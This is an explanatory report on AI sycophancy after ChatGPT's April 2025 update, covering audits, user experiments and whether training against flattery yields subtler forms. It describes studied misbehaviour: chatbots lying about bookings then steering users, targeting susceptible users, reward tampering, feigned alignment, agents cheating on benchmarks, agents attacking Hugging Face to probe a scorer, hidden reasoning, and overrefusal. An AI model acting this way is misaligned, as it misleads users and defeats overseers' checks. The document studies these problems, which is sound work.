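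Heavy users can also still get a lot of flattery after a large percentage fall. Suppose one reply in ten was sycophantic before and the rate fell by 69%. Someone who sends ten messages a week would go from one sycophantic reply a week to about one every three weeks. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. At that rate, a user would still get more than 45 sycophantic replies a week. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though lonely or unwell people may use it more.

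#### What the independent audit adds

Kirgis and colleagues confirm the direction of OpenAI's claim with a different method and human graders. But GPT‑5 did much worse in their tests than a fall of 69% suggests. It still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn and praised the user more often than it pushed back. Stronger acts count for more in this average, so it could reflect a mildly gushing phrase in every reply or a very sycophantic one in every third. Either way, the conversations contained plenty of sycophancy, at least with a simulated user who invited it.

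GPT‑4o behaved about twice as badly through the API as on the website, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. The researchers assumed, from OpenAI's documentation, that both routes led to the same underlying model. If so, much of the improvement in GPT‑4o came from what OpenAI had added around the model, such as its instructions or the system that moved sensitive conversations elsewhere. These additions protected many website users, but the model itself still tended to behave badly.

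Even on the website, GPT‑4o could make matters worse. In one conversation about a vaccine conspiracy, it told the simulated user, "You're not imagining a conspiracy" and offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials. After writing the memo, it said the result read like a real leak and offered to add a fake official denial. GPT‑5 timed its suggestions of outside help better. It made them more often as a conversation went on, whereas GPT‑4o made them most often near the beginning and then less and less.

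The audit used only 14 opening prompts and a simulated user that no one has checked against real users, and its two human graders agreed only moderately. It also couldn't test ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which OpenAI suspects makes sycophancy worse in some cases. But clinicians and other researchers reached similar conclusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the watchdog group Common Sense Media, found GPT‑5 better than GPT‑4o at recognising mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. An MIT laboratory found GPT‑5 much improved in simulated crises but still weak when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

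The same audit shows that such findings can go out of date within two months. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with mid-August results on the same prompts from SpiralBench, an earlier benchmark by Sam Paech, who also co-wrote the audit. In August, GPT‑5 had shown about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October, under the same name, it showed about ten times as much good as bad. OpenAI had released a new version of ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It claimed that this work cut unsatisfactory responses in conversations about distress by 65% to 80%. That update may well explain the reversal. If so, it is encouraging that OpenAI could improve a model after release, but a later update could undo the gain just as quietly.

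#### Models released in 2026

By the time Kirgis and colleagues published their audit in April 2026, OpenAI had retired both of the models they tested from ordinary use in ChatGPT. It had also retired GPT‑5.1 on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Independent researchers take months to run and publish a careful audit, and a company can replace the model twice in that time. Comparable independent results for the models people use now are hard to find, so the remaining evidence is the developers' own figures.

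Anthropic's figures show a small improvement from an already low average score, but the same average can result from very different behaviour. An average of 1.60 could mean that 60 in every 100 investigations scored 2 and the rest scored 1, which would be trivial, or that about 7 in every 100 scored 10 and the rest scored 1, which would be alarming. Anthropic published the averages without error margins. It also designed the investigations to draw out bad behaviour, so the averages don't measure how often Claude flatters people in everyday use.

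OpenAI's system card for GPT‑5.5 gives scores for disallowed content such as harassment, hate and encouragement of self-harm, and the model does about as well as its predecessor. These scores can't extend the sycophancy measurements from GPT‑5, because a chatbot can refuse every forbidden request and still tell a shopkeeper that a failing branch is sound. There is also no public measurement of how the later changes in personality affected sycophancy. GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2 may have become warmer without becoming more sycophantic, or they may have lost some of GPT‑5's improvement.

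OpenAI took about a day to roll back the April update, which ended the most absurd flattery. It took another 101 days to replace the restored model as ChatGPT's default with one trained to be less sycophantic. It withdrew GPT‑4o from ChatGPT altogether 291 days after the rollback began. The available evidence suggests that the underlying tendency became much weaker over those months but did not disappear. The two tests with public definitions of sycophancy mainly measure open praise and excessive agreement, which a careful reader can recognise in the output. If newer models have learned to please people by disagreeing with them gently, as Goedecke suspects, they could score well on every test in the table.

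## Whether people notice approval-seeking that is not obvious

To catch subtle flattery, users would have to both recognise it and mind it. Several experiments published since the rollback are relevant, though none of those below directly tests whether people can tell when a chatbot is flattering *them*.

### People who received the flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, in which an AI model excessively affirms users themselves, including their actions and self-image. A model can do this while contradicting the user, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you".

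The researchers first tested 11 models, including GPT‑4o, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every case the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. Some got a model that took their side about as often as leading commercial models do, and the rest got one that disapproved. The table shows the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on a seven-point scale.

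| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher and trusted the source more. It is less clear whether they noticed the sycophancy, because the article reports no direct test of this. The best evidence is that participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Those who did so probably hadn't recognised the sycophancy, but their comments don't show how many people noticed it and enjoyed it anyway.

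The preference was fairly small. If the two live-chat groups were about equal in size, the published confidence intervals imply that sycophancy raised quality ratings by about a third of a standard deviation. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic model would give the higher rating about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. A single user would hardly notice a difference that size in their own ratings, but it could easily show up in a reward signal built from millions of clicks. The effect on people's belief that they were right was nearly twice as large, at about 0.6 standard deviations.

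In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues made some replies warm and informal and others neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how far a sycophantic reply persuaded people that they had been right. This is a problem for the optimists, because users noticed the April update's sycophancy by its gushing tone. A developer who removed only that tone would remove the cue and leave much of the effect on users' judgement. Telling people that a reply came from an AI system didn't protect them either, although they trusted it less than the same reply labelled as human.

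The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that readers often took neutral replies as quiet approval. Some of the preference for endorsement may therefore be a dislike of being told off. In the live chats, the model also had only the participant's side of the story, and some of the endorsements may have been deserved.

### People who read someone else's conversation

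Approval-seeking is easier to notice in someone else's conversation. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked 877 people to read a conversation between a chatbot and another user and then rate the chatbot. In two of the three samples, totaling 586 people, the chatbots had instructions either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them.

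Readers could easily tell the flattering chatbots from the challenging ones. In the first of these samples, readers rated the flattering chatbots 4.09 for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 5 and the challenging ones 2.70, a gap of 2.3 standard deviations. With a gap that large, someone who had read a flattering conversation would give a higher score than someone who had read a challenging one about 95% of the time. In the other sample, the gap was smaller but still very large, at about 1.6 standard deviations.

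What readers thought of the sycophancy depended on its form. The researchers' questionnaire separates three components, and only one of them put people off:

- **Obsequiousness**, such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please, went with lower trust (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the two samples) and lower ratings for the quality of the information.
- **Excitement** about the conversation went with higher trust (0.24 and 0.25) and higher ratings.
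- **Uncritical agreement** had almost no relation to trust (−0.01 and 0.02) or to the quality ratings.

Readers noticed the agreement and did not hold it against the chatbot. But the questionnaire covers only whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed with their points and questioned their assumptions. A reader can answer these questions correctly without knowing whether the user deserved support.

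*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* proposes that an answer is sycophantic only if three things are true: the user has given some cue, such as a belief or a hope; the answer shifts towards it; and the answer is worse as a result, perhaps because it leaves out a correction. Anyone can check the first two by reading the conversation. The third is harder to check because the reader has to know what a better answer would have contained, and the shopkeeper who blames the weather for a failing branch doesn't know that.

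Rehani and colleagues suspect that people are less likely to notice flattery when it is aimed at them. If someone thinks their view makes sense, a chatbot that agrees with them seems to have good judgement. The researchers also cite earlier marketing research in which flattery won people over even when it was clearly insincere, so noticing flattery may not protect people much from its effects.

### Praise for ordinary ideas

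People begin to disagree about praise once it becomes mild, though it ought to be the easiest form of approval-seeking to see. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) compared how much a model praised a user with how much the user's contribution deserved, given what one would expect of that person. For example, a five-year-old deserves some congratulation for getting a sum right, but an engineer does not.

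By this measure, 15.1% of answers from OpenAI's GPT‑5.4 and 12.0% of those from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise. Two open models had higher rates, 29.0% and 32.3%. The rates depend on the researchers' mixture of invented users and tasks, so they don't measure how often people meet such praise in daily use. The differences between subjects are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 0.3% of answers about chemistry and 41.9% of those about moral questions, which have no answer key to check the praise against.

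The models mostly praised what users had written and tended to call ordinary thoughts insightful or nuanced. In one test, a user offered the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the tension between "jumble" and "balance" "genuinely interesting".

To test whether others would recognise excessive praise, the researchers gave two American schoolteachers with more than 30 years' experience a definition of praise and asked them to mark the answers that had too much of it. The teachers' agreement was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each marked about 18% of the answers, roughly the researchers' own rate, then when one teacher called an answer excessive, the other would have agreed about two times in three, even though both were used to judging other people's work and knew what to look for. No users took part,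 so the study can't show whether users notice this sort of praise in their own conversations or rate answers higher because of it.

AI judges had the same difficulty. The three AI models that Rehani and colleagues used as raters separated the flattering chatbots from the challenging ones almost perfectly. But in a test by Vennemeyer and colleagues, GPT‑5.4 in effect scored an answer with excessive praise above one without it only 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers' own measure reached 92% on the same test and 84% when they used the teachers' judgements as the standard. This gives the optimists some support, since a check designed for mild praise caught much of what a general-purpose judge missed.

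### Wrong answers that look right

An answer can also win approval without any praise, by looking correct when it isn't. The best-known experiment on this is fairly old, and its central claim has not held up well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared each of two small open models before and after RLHF. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve assigned problems.

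Thirty-five of the evaluators were experienced in reading and question-answering, and had three minutes to check each answer. The other 10 were students who knew the programming language. They had ten minutes to check each program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers paid both groups more for correct verdicts. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes much harder to catch.

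| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted verdicts of people judging similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the reading task, the evaluators ended up approving more than half of the wrong answers, which is worse than chance. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the full set. The evaluators spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model, so they hadn't become lazy.

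Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found that the training software cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fewer than 500. In roughly 87% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. Neither the reward model nor the model being trained could tell right answers from wrong ones, so training could do little except make the arguments sound more persuasive.

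Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason in writing before answering. This time training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The original result therefore seems to have depended on the older model or the way it answered, as well as on the missing text.

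The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, the software cut about a third of the problems short, but they said they would be somewhat surprised if faults like this explained most of the effect there.

The original researchers defended their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They said that many developers cut long texts, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check it. That is reasonable to study, but the critics have the stronger argument because the original paper mentioned neither condition and presented the result as a product of standard training.

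But their criticism is mainly about how the model came to be misleading, and it has less bearing on whether people notice. Regardless of how the model learned to invent evidence, experienced readers who had the passage in front of them approved about two-thirds of its wrong answers. They had only three minutes, which is enough to read about a fifth of such a passage at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. Evaluators with an hour would surely have done better, but probably few chatbot users would spend an hour on one reply.

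The critics doubt that the 2024 experiment shows much about training on paid raters' verdicts, but they accept that training on users' reactions has made deployed models mislead people. The thumbs signal in the April update came from users.

### Work that people hand over

People who delegate a long task to an AI system often see only the result and the system's own account of how it got there. The closest thing here to subtle approval-seeking in ordinary use is the skipped work Ryan Greenblatt described in the Redwood Research essay on Claude models, but one person's examples can't show how common the problem is.

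How soon someone finds skipped work depends heavily on where they look. Suppose an AI system reports 40 completed items but skipped the work on four of them. A user who checks five at random has a 43% chance of finding at least one skipped item. If the skipped items are all among the ten hardest, and the user checks five of those ten, the chance rises to 98%. A user who checks five easy items will find nothing wrong and trust the report more. Greenblatt's account suggests checking the hard items, but those also take the most time and skill to check.

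METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, had a related problem in June 2026 when it measured the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The result depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated, and METR did not regard its figures as robust.

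The choice can change the measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person eight hours. It solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40. If the cheating counts as success, the model completes 60% of the tasks, and its time horizon is longer than eight hours. If the cheating counts as failure, it completes 40%, and the horizon is shorter than eight hours. If the testers leave those attempts out, it completes 40 of 80, or 50%, and the horizon is exactly eight hours.

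METR could raise the question only because it had identified the cheating. This supports the optimists, since specialists who inspect a model's work can catch things that its score doesn't show. Ordinary users rarely have time for such inspection, and inspecting the Potemkin work that Redwood Research fears would be even harder.

### How long detection took

Two incidents in 2026 allow a rough comparison with the April update, although they were far more serious and did not involve flattery.

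Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. The other incident, in June 2026, involved access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. It came to light about two months later.

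| Case | Began | Recognised | Detection delay | Was it approval-seeking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | 24 April 2025, or possibly 27 March | 27 April 2025 | Three days, or possibly a month | Yes |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026, by OpenAI | Nine days, or a week after the attack ended | Probably in part, given METR's account of the scorer |
| Access to the Medicare portal | June 2026 | About two months later | About two months | Nothing here suggests so; it bears only on detection |

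Three cases are too few to establish a trend. The delays get longer down the table, but the cases also become less visible to the public. Hundreds of millions of people could see ChatGPT's replies, whereas nobody outside OpenAI was watching its agents take a test.

The optimists can fairly say that people found the problem in every case, and that the responses became stronger. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew one update. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August 2026. In September it paused training again. The Associated Press linked that pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer, though the Press Trust of India reported a different trigger. Pauses like these cost a company much more than a rollback, so they are better evidence that it will act on bad news.

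But OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, so the pause could help to prevent another attack but came too late to stop that one. A list of known cases also makes detection look faster than it is, because a case that began last month can appear in the table only if somebody recognised it within a month.

The victim of the Hugging Face attack also had good reason to investigate, and disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Subtle approval-seeking may not give anyone such a reason. The participants who praised a sycophantic model's fairness had no complaint, and a user whose AI system skipped the hardest part of a job may be satisfied until something breaks.

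## Whether training against flattery produces subtler forms

Satisfied users don't complain, so a lack of complaints can't show whether training out gushing praise produced honest answers or subtler ways of pleasing people. The strong pessimist case depends on displacement, in which the subtler forms become more common in absolute terms. Researchers can look for this by training against an obvious fault and then checking for less obvious ones. Several teams have done something close to this since 2024, with conflicting results. Much of the conflict may depend on whether the model still earned reward for approval during the correction.

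### A booking assistant that stopped lying

The best evidence for displacement comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal OpenAI added to GPT‑4o's training five months later, in the April update. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that had already been through safety training. Other AI models played the users and gave the ratings. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations with the updated version.

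The experiments used four kinds of conversation. Some users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and rated it well if it supported them. Others asked political questions that revealed their opinions. A third group wanted advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time. The rest asked for help booking something, such as a flight, but the chatbot's tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. These users tended to give a thumbs-down to a chatbot that admitted the error.

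Within a few rounds, the chatbots were encouraging drug use and violence, agreeing with extreme political views, leaving out the dangers of whatever the user was considering, and claiming to have made bookings that didn't exist. Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large, also became much worse.

Few real users would reward a therapist for endorsing drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy conversations with a group in which only a small minority of users were susceptible. Even when only 2% were, the chatbot learned to recognise them from cues about their character. It encouraged their harmful urges and behaved properly with everyone else.

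Standard tests would probably miss this behaviour. Suppose such a chatbot misbehaves in nine out of ten conversations with the susceptible 2%, or 1.8% of all its conversations. Someone who reads 100 real conversations at random has an 84% chance of seeing at least one bad one. But a benchmark whose questions contain no sign of a susceptible user may never trigger the behaviour. When Williams and colleagues gave the chatbot public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, it scored no worse than before the training.

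The researchers then tried two remedies. One was to mix in examples from standard safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it improved the chatbot's benchmark scores.

They also had another AI model read the conversations and discard the harmful ones before training, even if the user had rated them highly. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Travellers are unlikely to suspect a remark about the weather, whereas they will eventually discover that a ticket doesn't exist.

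This is displacement, because the filter blocked one way of avoiding a thumbs-down but left the ratings in place, and the filtering model often failed to flag the gentler behaviour as harmful. The hypothetical chatbot that learns to raise easy objections is another example of displacement.

The result shows that displacement can happen when a model learns from users' ratings, but not how often it happens in a commercial chatbot. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and acknowledged that the advice conversations were unrealistic. The change from lying to steering happened in only one of the four settings.

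### From flattery to tampering with the reward

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, also from 2024, is about more serious misbehaviour. Carson Denison and colleagues trained models in a series of environments, each easier to exploit than the last, beginning with mild forms of gaming such as sycophancy. They then gave the models a chance they had never had in training, to rewrite the code that calculated their own reward. A few did. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), this happened in fewer than 1% of attempts, and neither retraining the models to stop gaming nor training them to be harmless eliminated it.

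Tampering that survives a correction may simply be left over from before it, so this is not necessarily evidence that correcting sycophancy leaves something worse behind. If one attempt in 200 involved tampering before retraining and one in 400 did afterwards, the retraining would have halved the tampering without eliminating it. Displacement would require the rate to rise, and the review reports no rise. According to the review, the sequence of environments was also artificial and may have no counterpart in ordinary training.

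Later work supports the experiment's more basic finding, that a model can learn to game one task and then game others. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that learned low-stakes reward hacking from demonstrations and then found new hacks in other environments. In another experiment, which used a developer's production training, models that learned to hack coding tasks later pretended to be aligned and cooperated with malicious goals. These results are worrying, but they show bad habits spreading, and a correction might spread too. Nobody seems to have repeated either 2024 experiment in full on a model released in 2026.

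### Automated researchers and ten faults

The largest recent attempt to train out faults of this kind gives the optimists more support. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten faults, including sycophancy. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, and read the scores.

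Chen and colleagues measured success by how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

For example, a model that improves from 0.40 to 0.55 closes 25% of the gap. For each fault, the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five of these percentages, which is zero if any one test fails to improve.

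The best method closed 26% of the gap on sycophancy, the smallest gain of the ten. The report defines sycophancy as giving way to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth. The agents closed 82% of the gap on deception and 96% on reward hacking, where one of the tests came from Denison's study.

The gain on sycophancy carried over to other tests. The best method improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents never saw, in which a user builds a false assumption into a question and keeps pressing it over several turns. The improvement held on a model twice the size. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every fault.

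A less reassuring result on sycophancy came from a separate run that allowed only methods an AI judge considered surprising. The winning method scored higher than the original winner on the tests the agents were trying to improve on, but did worse in the Petri audit, where it was barely better than no training.

The researchers also looked for trade-offs among the faults. They had agents work for a week on two much larger open models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, and scored ten kinds of harm together, including sycophancy and emotional reliance. Of the 340 trained versions of the smaller model, 116 improved on all ten and only two became significantly worse on any. None of the 227 versions of the larger model became significantly worse on any. If suppressing one kind of harm usually brought out another, many more versions should have become worse on at least one.

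The one large side effect of the pressure to score well was that many versions refused harmless requests. The highest-scoring version of the smaller model closed 64.5% of the gap on sycophancy, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too often. The best version they accepted closed only 16.7%. Like the compulsive hedging at OpenAI, excessive refusal is a fault that users notice. The researchers caught it because they had expected it and decided in advance to measure it.

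In these experiments, unlike the booking experiment, nothing in the agents' training rewarded the models for pleasing users, so they had no reason to find a new way of doing it. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A correction may generalise well when approval no longer earns reward, but push the behaviour into another form when approval is still rewarded. This is only the most likely explanation, because the studies differ in many other ways, including their models and tests.

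### Whether a remedy for one form reaches the rest

Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with restrictions on what the agents could use, and reported the effect on two of the tests. One measures flattery in the model's feedback on users' work. The other comes closer to measuring a subtle form of sycophancy, because it uses Reddit disputes like those in the study by Cheng and colleagues, where participants often mistook a chatbot's partiality for fairness.

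| What the agents could use | Gap closed on feedback | Gap closed on Reddit disputes | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, public data | 41.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, any data | 37.0% | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 61.9% | 12.9% | 18.7% |
| Any method | 67.7% | 33.3% | 26.4% |

When the agents used ordinary fine-tuning, they greatly reduced flattering feedback but barely changed how often the model sided with the user in a dispute. Filtering would produce this pattern. They reduced both forms of sycophancy with self-distillation, which here means training the model to answer a user who applies pressure as it would answer one who doesn't. The overall score also covers a third test, which measures whether the model changes a factual answer to suit the user. Judging from the other figures, even the best method closed only about 8% of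 the gap on that test.

Partiality in disputes did not increase in any row, but this was partly guaranteed by the scoring, which gave zero to any method that worsened results on either test and so kept it from winning. The benchmark that the agents never saw is better evidence against displacement, because they could not select methods for doing well on it.

Remedies may work better on some forms of sycophancy partly because graders recognise those forms more easily. *Gotta Catch them all* compares three kinds: warm accommodation, flattery meant to win approval, and giving way to avoid conflict. The researchers told an open model, Gemma-2-9B, to adopt each manner in 948 situations, and had an AI judge sort the replies into five categories. The judge correctly identified 72.0% of the flattering replies but only 18.7% of the conflict-avoiding ones, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing.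 If a developer used this judge to train against each kind separately, the training would penalise most of the flattery but miss most of the conflict avoidance.

The researchers could tell the three kinds apart almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. All three also share one dominant pattern, which suggests that a single remedy could weaken them all. But removing the identified patterns changed the model's behaviour by less than 7%, so the model seems to have other ways of producing it. The researchers did not test a remedy and studied only one model, so how far a fix would transfer is unknown.

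In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), researchers used factual questions to find the parts of a model most involved in giving way to users, then deleted those parts. The model also gave way less often on other sets of questions, with other wording, and under other kinds of pressure. When the users' messages were more realistic, it abandoned its answer 35.7% of the time, down from 54.2%. The improvement did transfer, but between forms of sycophancy that are all easy to check against an answer key.

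In that test, instructing the model not to be sycophantic worked even better, and the more effective of two prompts cut the rate to 27.0%. But *SWAY* (2026) reports that a plain instruction not to be sycophantic had little effect on most models and made some more sycophantic. OpenAI's emergency prompt of April 2025 relied on the same kind of instruction.

The closest evidence from a deployed model is Anthropic's study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, quoted by Willison (2026). An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic then identified the situations in which Claude was most likely to give way on relationships and wrote artificial training conversations based on them. Claude Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and it also improved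 in other areas.

That is the opposite of what displacement predicts, and it happened in a product people use. But two versions of Claude differ in more than one batch of training data, so the new conversations may not explain the whole change. The classifier also checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held firm when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. Goedecke suspects gentle disagreement, which the classifier might count as pushing back, so more of it could have improved the score.

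### Finding a fault and training on the finding

A developer can use a detector such as Anthropic's classifier in two ways. One is to run it on a finished model, look for the cause of any fault it detects, and change the training to remove that cause. The other is to use the detector's score as a reward signal. Training then favours any change that improves the score, so hiding the fault from the detector earns as much reward as fixing it.

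Training against a detector can make its results less reliable, as some invented figures show. Suppose a developer applies a different remedy to each of 100 models, choosing the remedies without looking at the detector's scores. Twenty remedies cure the fault, two happen to hide it and 78 do nothing. If the detector has no other errors, 22 models pass, and 20 of them (91%) no longer have the fault. Now suppose the developer trains 100 models directly on the detector's score until they all pass, and that 60 lose the fault while 40 learn to hide it. This cures three times as many models, but only 60% of those that pass are cured, and the detector can't identify the 40 that still have the fault.

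Training on a detector can therefore be worthwhile, as long as the developer keeps another detector out of training. Bowman warns against repeatedly catching faults with the same few bumpers. This is a milder version of the same problem, because the developer uses the results only to decide whether to retrain.

Anthropic has seen this happen with a different fault. It trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its tests for misaligned behaviour, and the model then did better on that test but no better on separate automated audits. Anthropic called such training risky because it made misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Training on material quite unlike the tests worked better. The material included documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, stories about AI systems that behave admirably, and conversations in which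 Claude advises someone facing a difficult ethical choice.

In its work on relationship advice, Anthropic used what it had learned about Claude's sycophancy to write new training conversations. OpenAI went further with GPT‑5 and used a sycophancy score as a reward signal, so the separate audit by Kirgis and colleagues is more valuable than OpenAI's own figures.

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues used Petri only to check models that the agents had trained for other tests. In the week-long runs, and in a trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the agents were trying to improve the Petri score itself. That early version closed 65% of the gap across the ten faults, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released, but Petri could no longer serve as an independent check on the result. For the same reason, the absence of trade-offs in the week-long runs is weaker evidence.

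The agents also had an incentive to cheat. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, though none of those 39 was among the methods they reported. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. One agent planned to include a feature of the sycophancy test in its training data and "defend it as a generic pressure pattern".

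A benchmark with clear answers limits what an agent can do undetected. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) argues that on research tasks that are hard to supervise, even agents that don't intend sabotage could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments. Research on subtle sycophancy is probably one of those tasks.

Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning may likewise teach it to leave out incriminating thoughts while it goes on misbehaving. As of September 2026, OpenAI's stated practice is to keep this reasoning, known as the chain of thought, away from its automated graders. But OpenAI has admitted that graders saw the reasoning during some of the training of recent models, as Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses.

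### What nobody has measured in a deployed model

Nobody seems to have published a count of subtle approval-seeking in a public chatbot before and after a correction. OpenAI's figures for GPT‑5 and Anthropic's for Opus 4.7 both show a fall in the forms of approval-seeking that their graders detect. This is consistent with general improvement, but also with filtering or displacement.

Outsiders also don't know how much users' approval still counts in training, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much weight it gives each reward signal. If subtler flattery replaces the obvious kind mainly while approval still earns reward, the weight on approval is the most important missing fact about ChatGPT for this question.

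There also seems to be no published measurement of whether a deployed chatbot has learned to single out suggestible users, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did. Such targeting would barely change the average over all conversations. If a chatbot flattered 90% of a susceptible 2% of users and 5% of the rest, the overall rate would be 6.7%, and a developer could easily mistake the increase from 5% for an ordinary difference between two versions.

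## How much the episode should change anyone's mind, and what would settle the dispute

Much about deployed chatbots remains unmeasured, so people are still arguing over one flattering update that OpenAI withdrew within days. How much the episode should change their minds depends on what they would have predicted. An observation counts against a story only to the extent that it was less likely under that story than under the alternative. If one forecaster predicts a dry day and another predicts a dry morning followed by a storm, a dry morning doesn't help show which of them is right.

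### How far belief should move

Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the story is true, divided by its probability if the alternative is true. Multiplying the odds someone gave the story beforehand by this ratio gives the odds they should give it afterwards:

odds after = odds before × (probability if the story is true / probability if the alternative is true).

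In an illustrative case, someone gives a 50% probability to gradual failure by default, the story in which people lose control by degrees unless they do much more than fix faults as they appear. The alternative is that fixing faults as they appear is enough. This person then sees a developer quickly fix a crude failure. If they would have given a quick fix a probability of 0.7 under the story and 0.9 under the alternative, the likelihood ratio is 0.78, and their belief in the story falls to about 44%. If they would have given it only 0.2 under the story and still 0.9 under the alternative, the ratio is 0.22, and their belief falls to about 18%.

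| Belief in gradual failure beforehand | Afterwards, if the story made a quick fix 70% likely | Afterwards, if the story made it 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 18% |
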